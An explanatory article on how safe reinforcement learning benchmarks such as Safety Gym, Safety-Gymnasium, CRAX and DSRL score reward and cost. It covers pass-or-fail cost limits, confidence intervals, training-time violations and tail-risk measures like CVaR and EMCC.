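# Reporting safety-performance tradeoffs in safe reinforcement learning benchmarks

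## What a safe reinforcement learning benchmark measures

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, the agent, by trial and error. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and takes an action, and the environment returns a number, the reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds a separate number, the cost, which records unsafe events such as a robot hitting an obstacle. The aim is to collect as much reward as possible while keeping the cost under a limit. Researchers compare training methods on benchmarks, which are shared sets of simulated tasks with a scoring procedure. Each method gets one score for reward and one for cost. Which method looks best depends partly on how the researchers trained, selected, measured and averaged the agents.

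### Return, cost and the constrained problem

A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. In each state, it assigns a probability to each available action. A neural network usually computes these probabilities, and training adjusts the network's parameters. An episode is one attempt at the task, often 1,000 time steps long. A policy's return is the total reward it collects in one episode, averaged over episodes. Its cost is the total penalty it receives in one episode, also averaged over episodes. Many tasks give a penalty of 1 for every time step in which something unsafe happens and 0 otherwise, so a cost of 25 on these tasks means an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode.

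The standard formal problem is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Write π for a policy, r_t and c_t for the reward and the penalty at step t, and d for the cost limit, the largest average cost at which a policy counts as safe. The problem is then

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\pi) \le d,$$

$$J_R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T} c_t\Big].$$

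A policy is feasible if its cost, J_C, is at or below the limit d, and the solution is the feasible policy with the highest return. J_C is an expectation over all the episodes the policy could produce. Nobody observes this true cost, so a benchmark supplies a measured cost, which is the average over a finite number of episodes.

The formula above weights every step equally, as benchmarks do. Papers that derive training methods usually give later steps less weight. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017), for example, multiplies the reward and penalty at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 500 adds 1 to the undiscounted total penalty but less than 0.01 to the discounted total. A policy can therefore meet a limit under one definition and exceed it under the other.

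### Why two scores give no ranking

Suppose policy A has a return of 30 and a cost of 24, policy B a return of 27 and a cost of 30, and policy C a return of 22 and a cost of 10. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on both return and cost and better on at least one. A dominates B, so B should not come first in any sensible ranking. Neither A nor C dominates the other, because A has a higher return but C is safer.

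To order A and C, someone has to say what a unit of cost is worth. At a price of w units of return per unit of cost, A scores 30 − 24w and C scores 22 − 10w, so A leads as long as w is below 8/14, about 0.57, and C leads above that. The CMDP uses a limit in place of a price. At d = 25 both policies are feasible and A wins on return; at d = 15 only C is feasible. The policies are the same in both cases, and the person who set d decided the winner. (The usual defence of a limit is that safety saturates there, so that cutting cost further brings no meaningful gain.)

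### How the common methods treat cost

Most methods that recur in benchmark tables build on PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a widely used algorithm that raises return in small steps without accounting for cost. Benchmarks include plain PPO as a reference for the return an agent can achieve when trained without regard to safety.

The simplest safe variant uses a fixed penalty, subtracting the cost times a constant weight from the reward and running PPO on the result. The weight is hard to choose because, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei point out in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, no formula gives the right weight for a desired level of safety. The agent remains unsafe if the penalty is too small and may not learn anything if it is too large.

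PPO-Lagrangian learns the weight, a Lagrange multiplier λ, during training. It looks for a policy that maximises J_R − λ(J_C − d), raising λ when the measured cost is above the limit d and lowering it, but never below zero, when the cost is under the limit. The policy can break the limit while λ is still adjusting, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026). In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) traced the problem to the update rule, which responds only to the accumulated violation, so cost overshoots the limit and then oscillates around it. Their PID-Lagrangian method also responds to the current violation and its rate of change, which damps the oscillations.

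Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) applies the cost limit d at each update. It looks for the policy with the highest estimated return among those whose estimated cost is at most d and whose distance from the old policy is at most δ. Achiam and colleagues prove that the cost after an exact update exceeds d by at most √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)², where ε is the largest average change in future cost that the new policy's actions cause in any state. This bound is loose, at about 1,400 times ε when δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99.

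*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS, which starts from the same problem as CPO. FOCOPS first solves the problem over all possible policies, where the solution has a near-explicit formula, and then fits the neural network to that solution. A weight on cost in the formula rises when the policy breaks the limit. *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2022) introduces P3O, which adds a penalty to the PPO objective. The penalty is zero while the estimated cost is within the limit and grows in proportion to any excess. In theory, a finite penalty weight is enough if it is at least as large as the ideal Lagrange multiplier, but that multiplier isn't known in advance, and too large a weight makes the approximation worse.

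*Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) aims to keep every episode within the limit d, which is stricter than the CMDP's constraint on average cost. It treats d as a budget, shows the agent how much remains, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the agent has used it up. A benchmark that reports only average cost doesn't measure whether a method meets this stricter goal.

### The benchmarks

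Safety Gym, which Ray et al. released at OpenAI in 2019, set most of the conventions. It has three simulated robots (a point that moves on a plane, a car and a four-legged walker) and three tasks (reaching a goal, pressing a button and pushing a box). Each of the nine combinations comes with no hazards, some hazards or many, and the versions with hazards make up 18 environments with a safety constraint. The cost is 1 for each unsafe step, and episodes last 1,000 steps. The baseline experiments set the cost limit d to 25, so a policy may be unsafe in up to 2.5% of its steps.

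Ray and colleagues recommend three measures: the final policy's return, the final policy's cost, and the cost rate. The cost rate is the total cost during training divided by the number of training steps, so it reflects the agent's behavior throughout training. They rank every agent that breaks the cost limit below every agent that keeps it. Among the agents that keep it, they apply a dominance rule to return and cost rate, whereas the definition given earlier uses return and final cost.

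In Ray and colleagues' baseline results, averaged over the 18 environments, PPO-Lagrangian earned 24% of plain PPO's return and had 2.6% of its excess cost above the limit. CPO earned 78% of the return and had 59% of the excess cost. Neither method is better on both measures, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks higher only under the rule that meeting the cost limit comes before return. The results also contradicted the 2017 CPO paper, in which CPO enforced its limits better than a Lagrangian method (Achiam is an author of both papers). Ray and colleagues trained each method three times per environment, with a different random seed each time, and they caution that their hand-tuning does not show any method at its best.

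Two projects from Peking University continued this work. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt and extended the tasks on a maintained version of the physics simulator. It evaluates 16 algorithms on 54 environments, using the team's own code library, SafePO. It divides each return by plain PPO's return and each cost by the cost limit, so a normalized cost above 1.00 is a violation. *OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) is a library of several dozen training algorithms. It has no tasks of its own, so researchers run its algorithms on tasks such as those in Safety-Gymnasium.

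The most recent of these benchmarks is *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026), which runs the whole simulation on graphics processors. *CRAX* reports that its full evaluation takes two weeks on one such processor, compared with close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. It has eight tasks at three difficulty levels, again with d = 25, and tests plain PPO and seven safe methods, not including CPO, with ten seeds each. A method wins if it has the highest return among the methods whose cost is below 25. Over the 24 combinations of task and level, P3O won eight and was safe in 71%, whereas PPO-Lagrangian won two and was safe in 96%. Some CRAX tasks share a name with a Safety-Gymnasium task but are harder, so their scores can't be compared directly.

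### From a training run to a number in a table

PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9 on the easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task, in which a small robot moves between goals and avoids hazards. Both numbers depend on several decisions.

A method's benchmark results depend partly on its implementation and settings. When Ji and colleagues compared their SafePO library with the older Safety Gym code on the same goal task, PPO-Lagrangian's cost was 1.50 times the limit in SafePO and 0.77 times the limit in the older code. Researchers also choose hyperparameters, the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate. Tomilin and colleagues started from values that suited walking robots without constraints, then tried alternatives on three of the eight tasks, changing one setting at a time and using three seeds. Researchers have to decide how many alternatives to try,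 on which tasks, and whether to put the same effort into tuning every method.

CRAX trains with ten seeds, meaning ten independent runs, of 500 million steps each. The policy changes during a run, and a copy saved at one point is called a checkpoint. CRAX reports results for the final policy. Choosing the checkpoint with the best return, or the best one that met the limit, would give a different number from the same run.

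The next step is to measure the chosen policy. The main text of the CRAX paper describes 128 evaluation episodes of the final policy, but its appendix on settings says the reported scores come from episodes collected during training. The two can give different scores because the policy is still changing during training. Averaged over the ten seeds, PPO-Lagrangian has a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. That cost is below the limit of 25, so PPO-Lagrangian counts as safe, and it wins this task because no other safe method had a higher return. FOCOPS had a higher return, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was over the limit.

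### Standard deviation, standard error and confidence interval

Ten runs of one method give ten different costs. Their standard deviation, s, describes how far a typical run lies from the average of the runs. Adding runs improves the estimate of s but does not make s shrink, because s is a property of the method and the task. The standard error, s/√n for n runs, describes how far the average would typically move if someone repeated the experiment with n new seeds. Halving the standard error takes four times as many runs.

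A 95% confidence interval turns the standard error into a range. Researchers construct it so that, over many repeated experiments, 95% of such ranges would contain the true value. Here the true value is the average that the method would reach over endlessly many seeds. For a small number of runs the usual formula is the t-interval,

$$\bar{x} \pm t_{n-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where x̄ is the average of the runs and t_{n−1} is a multiplier from a standard table that allows for the uncertainty in s itself. For 95% intervals it is 2.26 with ten runs, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three.

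If the ten costs that average 24.9 had a standard deviation of 3 (an invented figure), the interval would be 22.8 to 27.0, too wide to show whether the method's true cost is above or below 25. With three runs and the same average and standard deviation, it would be 17.4 to 32.4. Extra evaluation episodes would not narrow the interval much, because they make the cost estimate for each trained policy more precise but don't change n, the number of training runs, or remove the differences between runs.

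Error bars in different papers can show different quantities. Zhang, Shen and colleagues ran five seeds for P3O and shaded one standard deviation around the average, while the bars in CRAX are 95% t-intervals over ten seeds. A standard deviation of 3 would appear as ±3 in the P3O plots and as ±2.1 in CRAX. With the same standard deviation, a 95% interval for the five P3O seeds would be ±3.7, wider than the shaded band. A t-interval assumes that runs are independent and their scores are roughly normally distributed. On the hardest CRAX tasks, an agent occasionally fails to learn anything useful. A few such runs among ten skew the scores, so the 95% confidence level is only approximate.

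## The cost limit as a pass-or-fail test

Researchers usually discard every method whose measured cost is above the limit d, then rank the rest by return. CRAX counts its wins this way. In the Safety-Gymnasium results, Ji and colleagues print costs over the limit in grey and use green for the highest return among the methods within the limit.

The rule treats costs of 5 and 24.9 as equally good, and costs of 25.1 and 250 as equally bad. Small differences in measured cost therefore matter only near the limit, where they can decide which method wins. This is a problem because many methods end up near the limit, since the most common training methods steer towards it.

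### Why costs gather at the limit

On most tasks an agent can earn more return by accepting more cost, so the best feasible policy has a true cost of exactly d, the limit. PPO-Lagrangian pushes the cost towards d, because its multiplier λ falls while the measured cost is under the limit and rises while it is over. Training therefore settles only when the cost is at the limit.

Suppose a method's true cost is μ, and its measured cost is an average over n runs with standard deviation s. If the errors are roughly normal, the probability of passing is

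$$P(\text{pass}) \approx \Phi\!\left(\frac{d-\mu}{s/\sqrt{n}}\right),$$

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. When μ = d the fraction is zero and the probability is one half, whatever n is. More runs or more evaluation episodes make the error smaller, but the measured cost still lands above the limit as often as below it. Extra runs help only when there is a gap to detect. With d = 25 and s = 3, a method with a true cost of 24 passes about 85% of the time with ten runs and almost always with a hundred.

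So a method that solves the constrained problem perfectly fails the test half the time. If five methods all have a true cost of exactly d, the one with the highest return wins in only half of repeated experiments. The method with the second-highest return wins in a quarter, and the third in an eighth.

### Two results near the limit

The easiest level of CRAX's Point Goal task comes close to this situation. Five of the seven safe methods have measured costs between 24.8 and 25.2. Two of these are PPO-Lagrangian, which wins with a cost of 24.9, and FOCOPS, which is disqualified with a cost of 25.1. Their costs differ by less than 1% of the limit, but FOCOPS's return is about 8% higher (37.2 versus 34.3).

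Tomilin and colleagues print no intervals beside these scores, but they report that with ten seeds the 95% interval on Point Goal is about ±5% of the average across all methods and both measures. By that rough guide, each cost is uncertain by about 1.2, six times the difference between them. The verdicts also change between their experiments. PPO with the PID multiplier had a cost of 25.1 over three seeds, which is unsafe, and 24.9 over ten seeds with the same settings, which is safe. In a three-seed test with a different learning rate for its cost weight, FOCOPS had a return of 37.3 and a cost of 24.9, which would have won the task.

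CRAX's summary columns, "Wins" and "Safe%" (the share of tasks on which a method was safe), depend on these pass-or-fail results. The table below shows both recomputed from the published averages, first at the cost limit of 25 and then with one unit of leeway. It includes CRPO, which takes a step to raise return when the estimated cost is within the limit and to lower cost otherwise.

| Method | Wins, cost below 25 | Wins, cost below 26 | Safe%, cost below 25 | Safe%, cost below 26 |
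|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O | 8 | 8 | 71 | 79 |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 5 | 83 | 92 |
| CRPO | 3 | 5 | 58 | 79 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 1 | 96 | 100 |

Raising the cost limit by one unit changes the winner on three of the 24 combinations of task and level. P3O stays in first place, but CRPO ties with FOCOPS. One of CRPO's two extra wins comes from a cost reported as 25.0, which CRAX counts as unsafe because it requires a cost strictly below the limit.

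A second example shows that two nearly identical averages can provide different evidence. *Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of setting λ in PPO: a fixed value, the standard gradient-ascent update and a PID update. On the Safety-Gymnasium task SafetyPointGoal1, with a cost limit of d = 25 and ten seeds, all three had costs above the limit, so the paper names no best method. The intervals below are 95% t-intervals computed from the paper's averages and standard deviations.

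| Setting of λ | Return | Cost ± standard deviation | 95% interval for cost | What the interval shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 23.8 | 25.48 ± 1.82 | 24.2 to 26.8 | Undecided |
| Gradient ascent | 22.8 | 25.52 ± 0.56 | 25.1 to 25.9 | Small violation |
| PID | 24.7 | 30.84 ± 1.98 | 29.4 to 32.3 | Large violation |

The pass-or-fail rule gives the same result for the fixed multiplier, gradient ascent and the PID update, even though their costs differ. The fixed multiplier may well be within the limit. The gradient-ascent runs vary so little that they do show a violation, but it is less than 4% of the limit. The PID update exceeds the limit by more than a fifth.

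### Limits that do not bind

A cost limit binds if it forces an agent to give up return. On some tasks the limit doesn't bind, so passing is weak evidence of how well a method handles safety. Plain PPO, which ignores cost, passes on three of CRAX's 24 combinations: Walker Pathway at the first two levels and Humanoid Height at the first. Every other method also passes on these three. PPO has the highest return on two of them, so it is credited with two safe wins, as many as PPO-Lagrangian. The same three combinations account for half of the passes by PPO-Sauté, CRAX's version of Sauté RL.

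By contrast, plain PPO breaks the limit on all 26 single-agent tasks for which Ji and colleagues list scores, with costs from 1.3 to 38 times the limit. Listing plain PPO's cost beside the other results is an easy check, but it isn't conclusive, because PPO may stay under the limit only because it hasn't found the risky behavior that earns more reward. On the first level of Humanoid Height, Tomilin and colleagues found that PPO met the limit but SAC, another standard algorithm that ignores cost, exceeded it.

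An agent can also pass by failing to learn the task. On the hardest level of Spider Lift, a six-legged robot must walk while keeping four feet off the ground. The five methods that met the limit had returns between 0.0 and 0.1, while the three that exceeded it had returns above 15. The test counts all five as safe and P3O's return of 0.1 as a win.

### Averaging over limits in offline benchmarks

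In offline reinforcement learning, an agent trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes without acting in the environment. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, introduced DSRL, a collection of such recordings for 38 tasks. They tested each method at three cost limits, because a method that works at one limit may fail at another. The limits are 20, 40 and 80 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 10, 20 and 40 on the others.

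At each limit they train with three seeds and evaluate each policy for 20 episodes. They normalize cost by the limit, as Safety-Gymnasium does (a small constant prevents division by zero), average the result over the three limits, and call a method safe if the average is below 1. With limits of 20, 40 and 80, and costs C₂₀, C₄₀ and C₈₀ at those limits, the score is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{C_{20}}{20}+\frac{C_{40}}{40}+\frac{C_{80}}{80}\right).$$

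Being well under a loose limit can therefore cancel out a violation of a strict one. For example, a policy that has the same cost C whatever the limit scores C/34.3, so it passes with any cost below 34.3, even though the strictest limit is 20.

The DSRL results include a method, BC-All, that imitates all the recorded episodes, safe and unsafe, without using the limit. On the PointGoal1 task it has a normalized cost of 0.95 and counts as safe. That score corresponds to a cost of about 32.6, which is 1.63 times the strictest limit, 0.81 times the middle one and 0.41 times the loosest. BC-All passes on seven of the 38 tasks, and on four of those its implied cost is above the strictest limit.

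Averaging scores over tasks can also hide a failure to meet the cost limit. BC-Safe, which imitates only the safe episodes, has an average normalized cost of 0.75 on the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, but its normalized cost on one of them, CarCircle2, is 3.38.

Reporting each limit separately would avoid this problem and still test adaptability. Some later work uses a single limit for each group of tasks. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the rest. This prevents slack at one limit from offsetting a violation at another, but the results don't show how the method behaves when the limit changes.

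### The case for a hard threshold

One response to these problems would be to drop the threshold and subtract a fixed penalty from return for each unit of cost, but this could let a method make up for large violations with high return, which a threshold prevents. In the Point Goal results, plain PPO has a return of 36.6 and a cost of 100.4, four times the permitted cost. It would still beat PPO-Lagrangian at any penalty below about 0.03 units of return per unit of cost.

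A pass-or-fail test also matches how people often state safety requirements. An engineer may have to show that a machine stays within a specification, and extra performance doesn't make up for a breach. Liu and colleagues rank their evaluation criteria by importance, with safety compliance first and reward second. A third advantage is that researchers can fix the threshold before they see any results, so they can't choose one afterwards that lets a favoured method pass.

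These are good reasons to define safety by a hard limit on the true cost, but they don't justify treating a measured average as the true cost. The four fixes below keep a limit and change how researchers train policies to meet it or judge policies against it.

### Four repairs

Researchers could state a tolerance and accept any measured cost up to, for example, 5% over the limit, which is 26.25 when d = 25. FOCOPS would then pass on Point Goal, and so would the fixed and gradient-ascent multipliers on SafetyPointGoal1, while the PID update would still fail. Given enough runs, a method whose true cost is exactly 25 would pass almost every time. But the tolerance only moves the threshold, so a method tuned to a cost of 26.25 would pass half the time, as a method at 25 does without the tolerance. Researchers would also need to justify the tolerance by what a unit of cost means on the task.

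Researchers could leave a safety margin by training with a stricter limit than the one they use to judge the result. Spoor and colleagues raise this possibility because Lagrangian methods do not strictly enforce their limits. If the method's average cost equals its training limit and single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3, a training limit of about 23.4 gives a ten-run average a 95% chance of being below an evaluation limit of 25. For each single run to have the same chance, the training limit would have to be about 20.

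The margin reduces return. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced return much more than raising it to 35 increased it. A margin suits someone who has to deploy the policy, but in a benchmark it is fair only if every method may use one and the paper states each method's training limit.

The share of seeds that meet the cost limit matters to a practitioner who trains only one policy, because an average doesn't show how often single runs break the limit. On SafetyPointButton1, the PID update in the study by Spoor and colleagues had a cost of 24.85 ± 8.39 and counted as the best feasible method at d = 25. If the costs of its runs are roughly normally distributed, about half of the runs broke the limit.

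As a ranking rule, though, the share of feasible runs has the same flaw as the test on the average, because each run passes or fails regardless of how far it exceeds the limit. On SafetyPointGoal1, the same normal approximation puts about 40% of the fixed-multiplier runs and 18% of the gradient-ascent runs within the limit, although their average costs are almost equal. The share is also imprecise with few seeds. If five out of ten runs are feasible, the 95% interval for the true share is about 19% to 81%.

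Researchers could call a method safe if the whole confidence interval for its cost is at or below the limit, unsafe if the whole interval is above it, and undecided otherwise. A method whose true cost is exactly at the limit would then be called safe only about 2.5% of the time, compared with 50% under the usual rule.

On published results, this verdict is often "undecided". Spoor and colleagues report 24 average costs at d = 25, for three settings of λ on eight tasks. The 95% t-intervals leave 13 undecided, of which the usual rule passes seven and fails six. Keswani and colleagues report that their method, FOCAL, satisfies the limit on all 26 tasks they tested. All 26 average normalized costs are below 1, but with three seeds the intervals leave 14 tasks undecided. On CarButton2, for example, the cost is 0.91 ± 0.41, and the interval reaches 1.9. The true cost may still be within the limit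 on all 14 tasks, but three runs are too few to show it.

Adding a tolerance makes the verdict more useful, because enough runs can then clearly show that a method whose cost is exactly d is safe. With a tolerance of 5%, gradient ascent on SafetyPointGoal1 changes from unsafe to safe, because its whole interval is below 26.25. The fixed multiplier remains undecided and needs more seeds.

A ranking also needs a rule for undecided methods. Accepting them would reward researchers for running few seeds, since a wide interval rarely shows a violation. Rejecting them requires evidence that a method meets the limit, which suits a claim of safety but favours cautious methods. With the rough ±5% intervals and no tolerance, all five methods near the limit on Point Goal are undecided. Neither rule ranks PPO-Lagrangian, the published winner, first. Accepting undecided methods puts FOCOPS first with a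 return of 37.2, while rejecting them puts PPO with a fixed penalty first with a return of 27.1 and a cost of 10.2.

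## Violations that the average final cost leaves out

The average cost leaves out how unsafe steps are distributed across episodes, even when there are enough runs to show that a method's true cost is within the limit. Suppose policy A takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, while policy B takes none in 95% of its episodes and 500 in the other 5%. Both have a true cost of exactly 25, so they are equally safe by the CMDP's definition. Someone who can tolerate brief contact with an obstacle but not prolonged contact would choose A, while someone for whom any contact ruins the episode would choose B.

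Published averages can conceal a few very bad results. In the OmniSafe results of Ji and colleagues, FOCOPS has a cost of 13.86 on SafetyHumanoidVelocity, where a humanoid robot has to run without exceeding a speed limit. That is well below the cost limit of 25, but the standard deviation is 39.33. Since costs can't be negative, such a wide spread around such a small average means that at least one of the scores was above 100. (The largest of a set of non-negative scores with average m and standard deviation s is at least m + s²/m. Here that is about 125, or slightly less if s is the sample standard deviation.)

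The average final cost also leaves out everything that happened before training ended.

### Violations during training

Unsafe steps matter when a physical robot learns by trial and error, though they harm nobody in a simulator. In *SHAPO*, Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026) therefore treat low total cost during training as the primary objective of safe exploration, alongside learning a policy with high return.

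The cost rate (total training cost divided by the number of training steps) lets safe periods offset unsafe ones. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a run that has a cost of 25 per episode throughout training and a run that has a cost of 75 per episode for the first fifth of training and 12.5 afterwards both have a cost rate of 0.025.

Tomilin and colleagues avoid this by counting only the excess over the limit. If Ĉ(t) is the measured cost per episode after t training steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, their cumulative violation is

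$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0\big)\, dt.$$

A value of 0.5 means the excess, averaged over training, was half the cost limit. In the example, the steady run scores 0 and the other scores 0.4, because it exceeded the limit of 25 by 50 for a fifth of training.

Tomilin and colleagues computed this measure for four methods on the easiest level of each CRAX task, along with reward efficiency, which is high when a method reaches a good return early. P3O had the highest average efficiency at 0.59, ahead of PPO-Lagrangian at 0.51 and PPO with the PID multiplier at 0.48. But it also had the highest cumulative violation on every task where any method broke the limit, except Point Circle. P3O's eight wins on final results are therefore no evidence that it learns safely.

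The difference between training and final results is clearest on Humanoid Velocity. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O all exceeded the limit of 25 during training, and P3O's average excess was larger than the limit itself. Yet their final costs were 12.0, 14.3 and 19.3, so all three met the limit. FOCOPS stayed within the limit throughout, but it barely learned the task, with a final return of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPO-Lagrangian. The PID version also violated the limit less during training than PPO-Lagrangian on every task where either violated it, a benefit of the PID multiplier that final costs don't show.

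Both measures depend on the length of training. If the run that started at 75 were extended to twice its length at a cost of 12.5, its cumulative violation would fall from 0.4 to 0.2, even though the early violations would be unchanged. Comparisons therefore need to use runs of equal length or report the total cost instead of a rate. Cumulative violation is also calculated from costs averaged over episodes, so a run whose policies all behaved like policy B would score 0.

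### The worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost of the worst share α of episodes. If F⁻¹(u) is the cost that a share u of episodes do not exceed, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F^{-1}(u)\, du.$$

At α = 0.05, policy A has a CVaR of 25 and policy B has a CVaR of 500. Estimating CVaR at a small α requires many evaluation episodes, since 100 episodes leave only five to average at α = 0.05.

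Percentiles are simpler but can change abruptly. Policy B's 95th percentile is 0 and its 96th is 500. Mani and colleagues use percentiles to test SHAPO, which makes training updates more cautious where small changes to the policy would make it worse. On two walking tasks, Ant and Walker2d, they count each fall as a violation. They report that SHAPO lowers the 95th percentile of cost per episode on Ant, but for Walker2d they report the 80th percentile because the 95th stayed near one. So SHAPO made falls less common on Walker2d, but at least about one episode in twenty still ended in a fall. Choosing the percentile after seeing the results weakens the evidence, as choosing the cost limit afterwards would.

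### Long unsafe stretches

Twenty-five unsafe steps scattered over an episode may be 25 brief slips, while 25 in a row may mean that the robot is stuck in a dangerous place. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure of this difference, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They calculate it from rollouts, the batches of episodes that an agent collects between updates:

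1. For each episode, find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length.
2. Take the largest of these fractions in each rollout.
3. Average the results over the rollouts in one third of training, using only the worst 10% of rollouts.

An EMCC of 0.47 means that, in the worst tenth of rollouts, the longest unsafe stretch took up an average of 47% of the episode.

The table shows their results on SafetyPointGoal1, averaged over three seeds, with ten evaluation episodes after training. TRPO-Lag and SAC-Lag add a Lagrange multiplier to the standard algorithms TRPO and SAC. SAC-LB replaces the multiplier with a smoothed barrier function, and WCSAC constrains the CVaR of cost instead of the average cost.

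| Method | Return | Final cost | CVaR, worst half | Cost rate | EMCC, first third | EMCC, last third |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lag | −1.57 | 27.07 | 49.00 | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| CPO | −0.36 | 42.60 | 85.20 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| SAC-Lag | 25.73 | 57.07 | 83.00 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 |
| SAC-LB | 26.41 | 64.60 | 96.93 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| WCSAC | −5.09 | 42.03 | 73.13 | 0.16 | 0.47 | 0.34 |

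CPO and WCSAC have almost the same final cost but differ in the other columns. CPO's CVaR is exactly twice its average cost, so all of its cost came from the worse half of its evaluation episodes. WCSAC's cost was spread more evenly, but its cost rate during training was at least ten times CPO's and its unsafe stretches were longer. CPO therefore looks safer during training. WCSAC looks slightly better on the worst final episodes, but 30 evaluation episodes per method are too few to settle this.

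EMCC is flawed for comparing methods with different rollout sizes, because step 2 takes a maximum and larger rollouts therefore tend to score worse. In these experiments, TRPO-Lag and CPO collected ten episodes per rollout and the other three methods collected one. If each episode had a 10% chance of containing a long unsafe stretch, 10% of the one-episode rollouts would contain one, compared with 65% of the ten-episode rollouts. CPO had a lower EMCC than WCSAC despite its larger rollouts, which makes that result convincing. Eckel and colleagues also point out that SAC-Lag had a much lower EMCC than TRPO-Lag on SafetyPointCircle1, despite a higher cost rate and final cost. That comparison is weaker, because TRPO-Lag's rollouts there held 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's held one.

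A low EMCC can also come from a policy that breaks the limit quickly every time. Eckel and colleagues built a small task, Circle2D, in which an agent tries to get close to the centre of a forbidden zone. On the hardest level, TRPO-Lag learned to walk straight through the zone. Its final cost was 9.00, above the limit of 5, but its EMCC in the last third of training was only 0.19, the lowest of the five methods, because the crossing took about nine of the 50 steps in an episode.

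### Safe episodes and the largest violation

Some applications require every episode to be safe. Yun, Li and Azizan (2026), in *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning*, test for this by reporting the share of episodes without any violation and the largest violation in metres. They train each method with ten seeds and evaluate each policy for 1,000 episodes. In one task a vehicle has to stay within 1.8 metres of the centre of a lane, and in the other a quadrotor has to fly a loop without rising above 3 metres. In both tasks, the path the agent is meant to follow leaves the safe region, so following it closely conflicts with safety.

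The share of safe episodes and the largest violation can rank methods in opposite orders. On the lane task, CPO was safe in 64.2% of episodes and SAC-Lag in only 30.0%, but CPO's largest violation was 76.94 metres and SAC-Lag's was 1.03 metres. With the quadrotor, CPO was again safe more often than SAC-Lag (70.0% versus 58.6%), but its largest violation was greater (2.41 versus 1.79 metres). The share of safe episodes alone would also exaggerate the failure of a quadrotor policy trained with a high fixed penalty, which was safe in 99.9% of episodes and had a largest violation of 4 millimetres.

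The largest violation observed depends on the number of evaluation episodes. If a policy fails badly in one episode out of 1,000, an evaluation of 100 episodes will miss the failure about 90% of the time. Yun and colleagues' method had no violations in 10,000 episodes on either task. For the ten trained policies taken together, this supports a failure rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence. The stronger claim that violations cannot happen rests on their mathematical proof, which assumes, among other things, an accurate model of how the robot moves.

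### When episodes end early

When a fall ends the episode, the agent stops accumulating cost. Suppose an agent falls after 100 steps, 20 of which were unsafe. Its cost of 20 is within a limit of 25, but 20% of its steps were unsafe. That is eight times the 2.5% that the limit allows over a full 1,000-step episode.

On SafetyHopperVelocity, where a one-legged robot must hop below a speed limit, Eckel and colleagues found that TRPO-Lag had a lower cost per episode than SAC-LB in the first third of training, but its episodes were much shorter. Its EMCC, which divides by episode length, was higher, at 0.85 compared with 0.76. The difference in rollout size could explain some or all of that gap, so cost per step and average episode length would be useful checks.

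Some training methods end the episode once the agent reaches its cost limit. Ji and colleagues note that this is why some costs in the OmniSafe results are exactly 25.00. Readers can learn almost nothing about the policy from such a score, because an agent that reaches the limit after 50 steps gets the same cost as one that reaches it after 950. The policy counts as safe if the benchmark requires a cost of at most 25, but not if the cost must be strictly below 25. If the deployed system will have the same cut-off, the capped cost is a fair measure of the whole system. Otherwise, researchers should evaluate the policy without the cut-off. In both cases, they should report how many episodes ended early.

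### Removing extreme episodes

OmniSafe's *Case Study*, a page of the library's documentation, compares methods by the return and cost of all their training episodes. It uses the largest violation as one sign of instability, but its plots leave out data points beyond three standard deviations, so they may omit the violations that matter most to the comparison.

Suppose 99% of episodes have a cost of 20 and 1% have a cost of 1,000. The average is 29.8, which exceeds a limit of 25. The standard deviation is about 98, so the filter removes every episode with a cost above roughly 322, and the average of the rest is 20. The filter would still remove the rare episodes if their cost were higher, because the standard deviation would also increase. When costs take only two values, the filter removes the higher value whenever it occurs in fewer than 10% of episodes.

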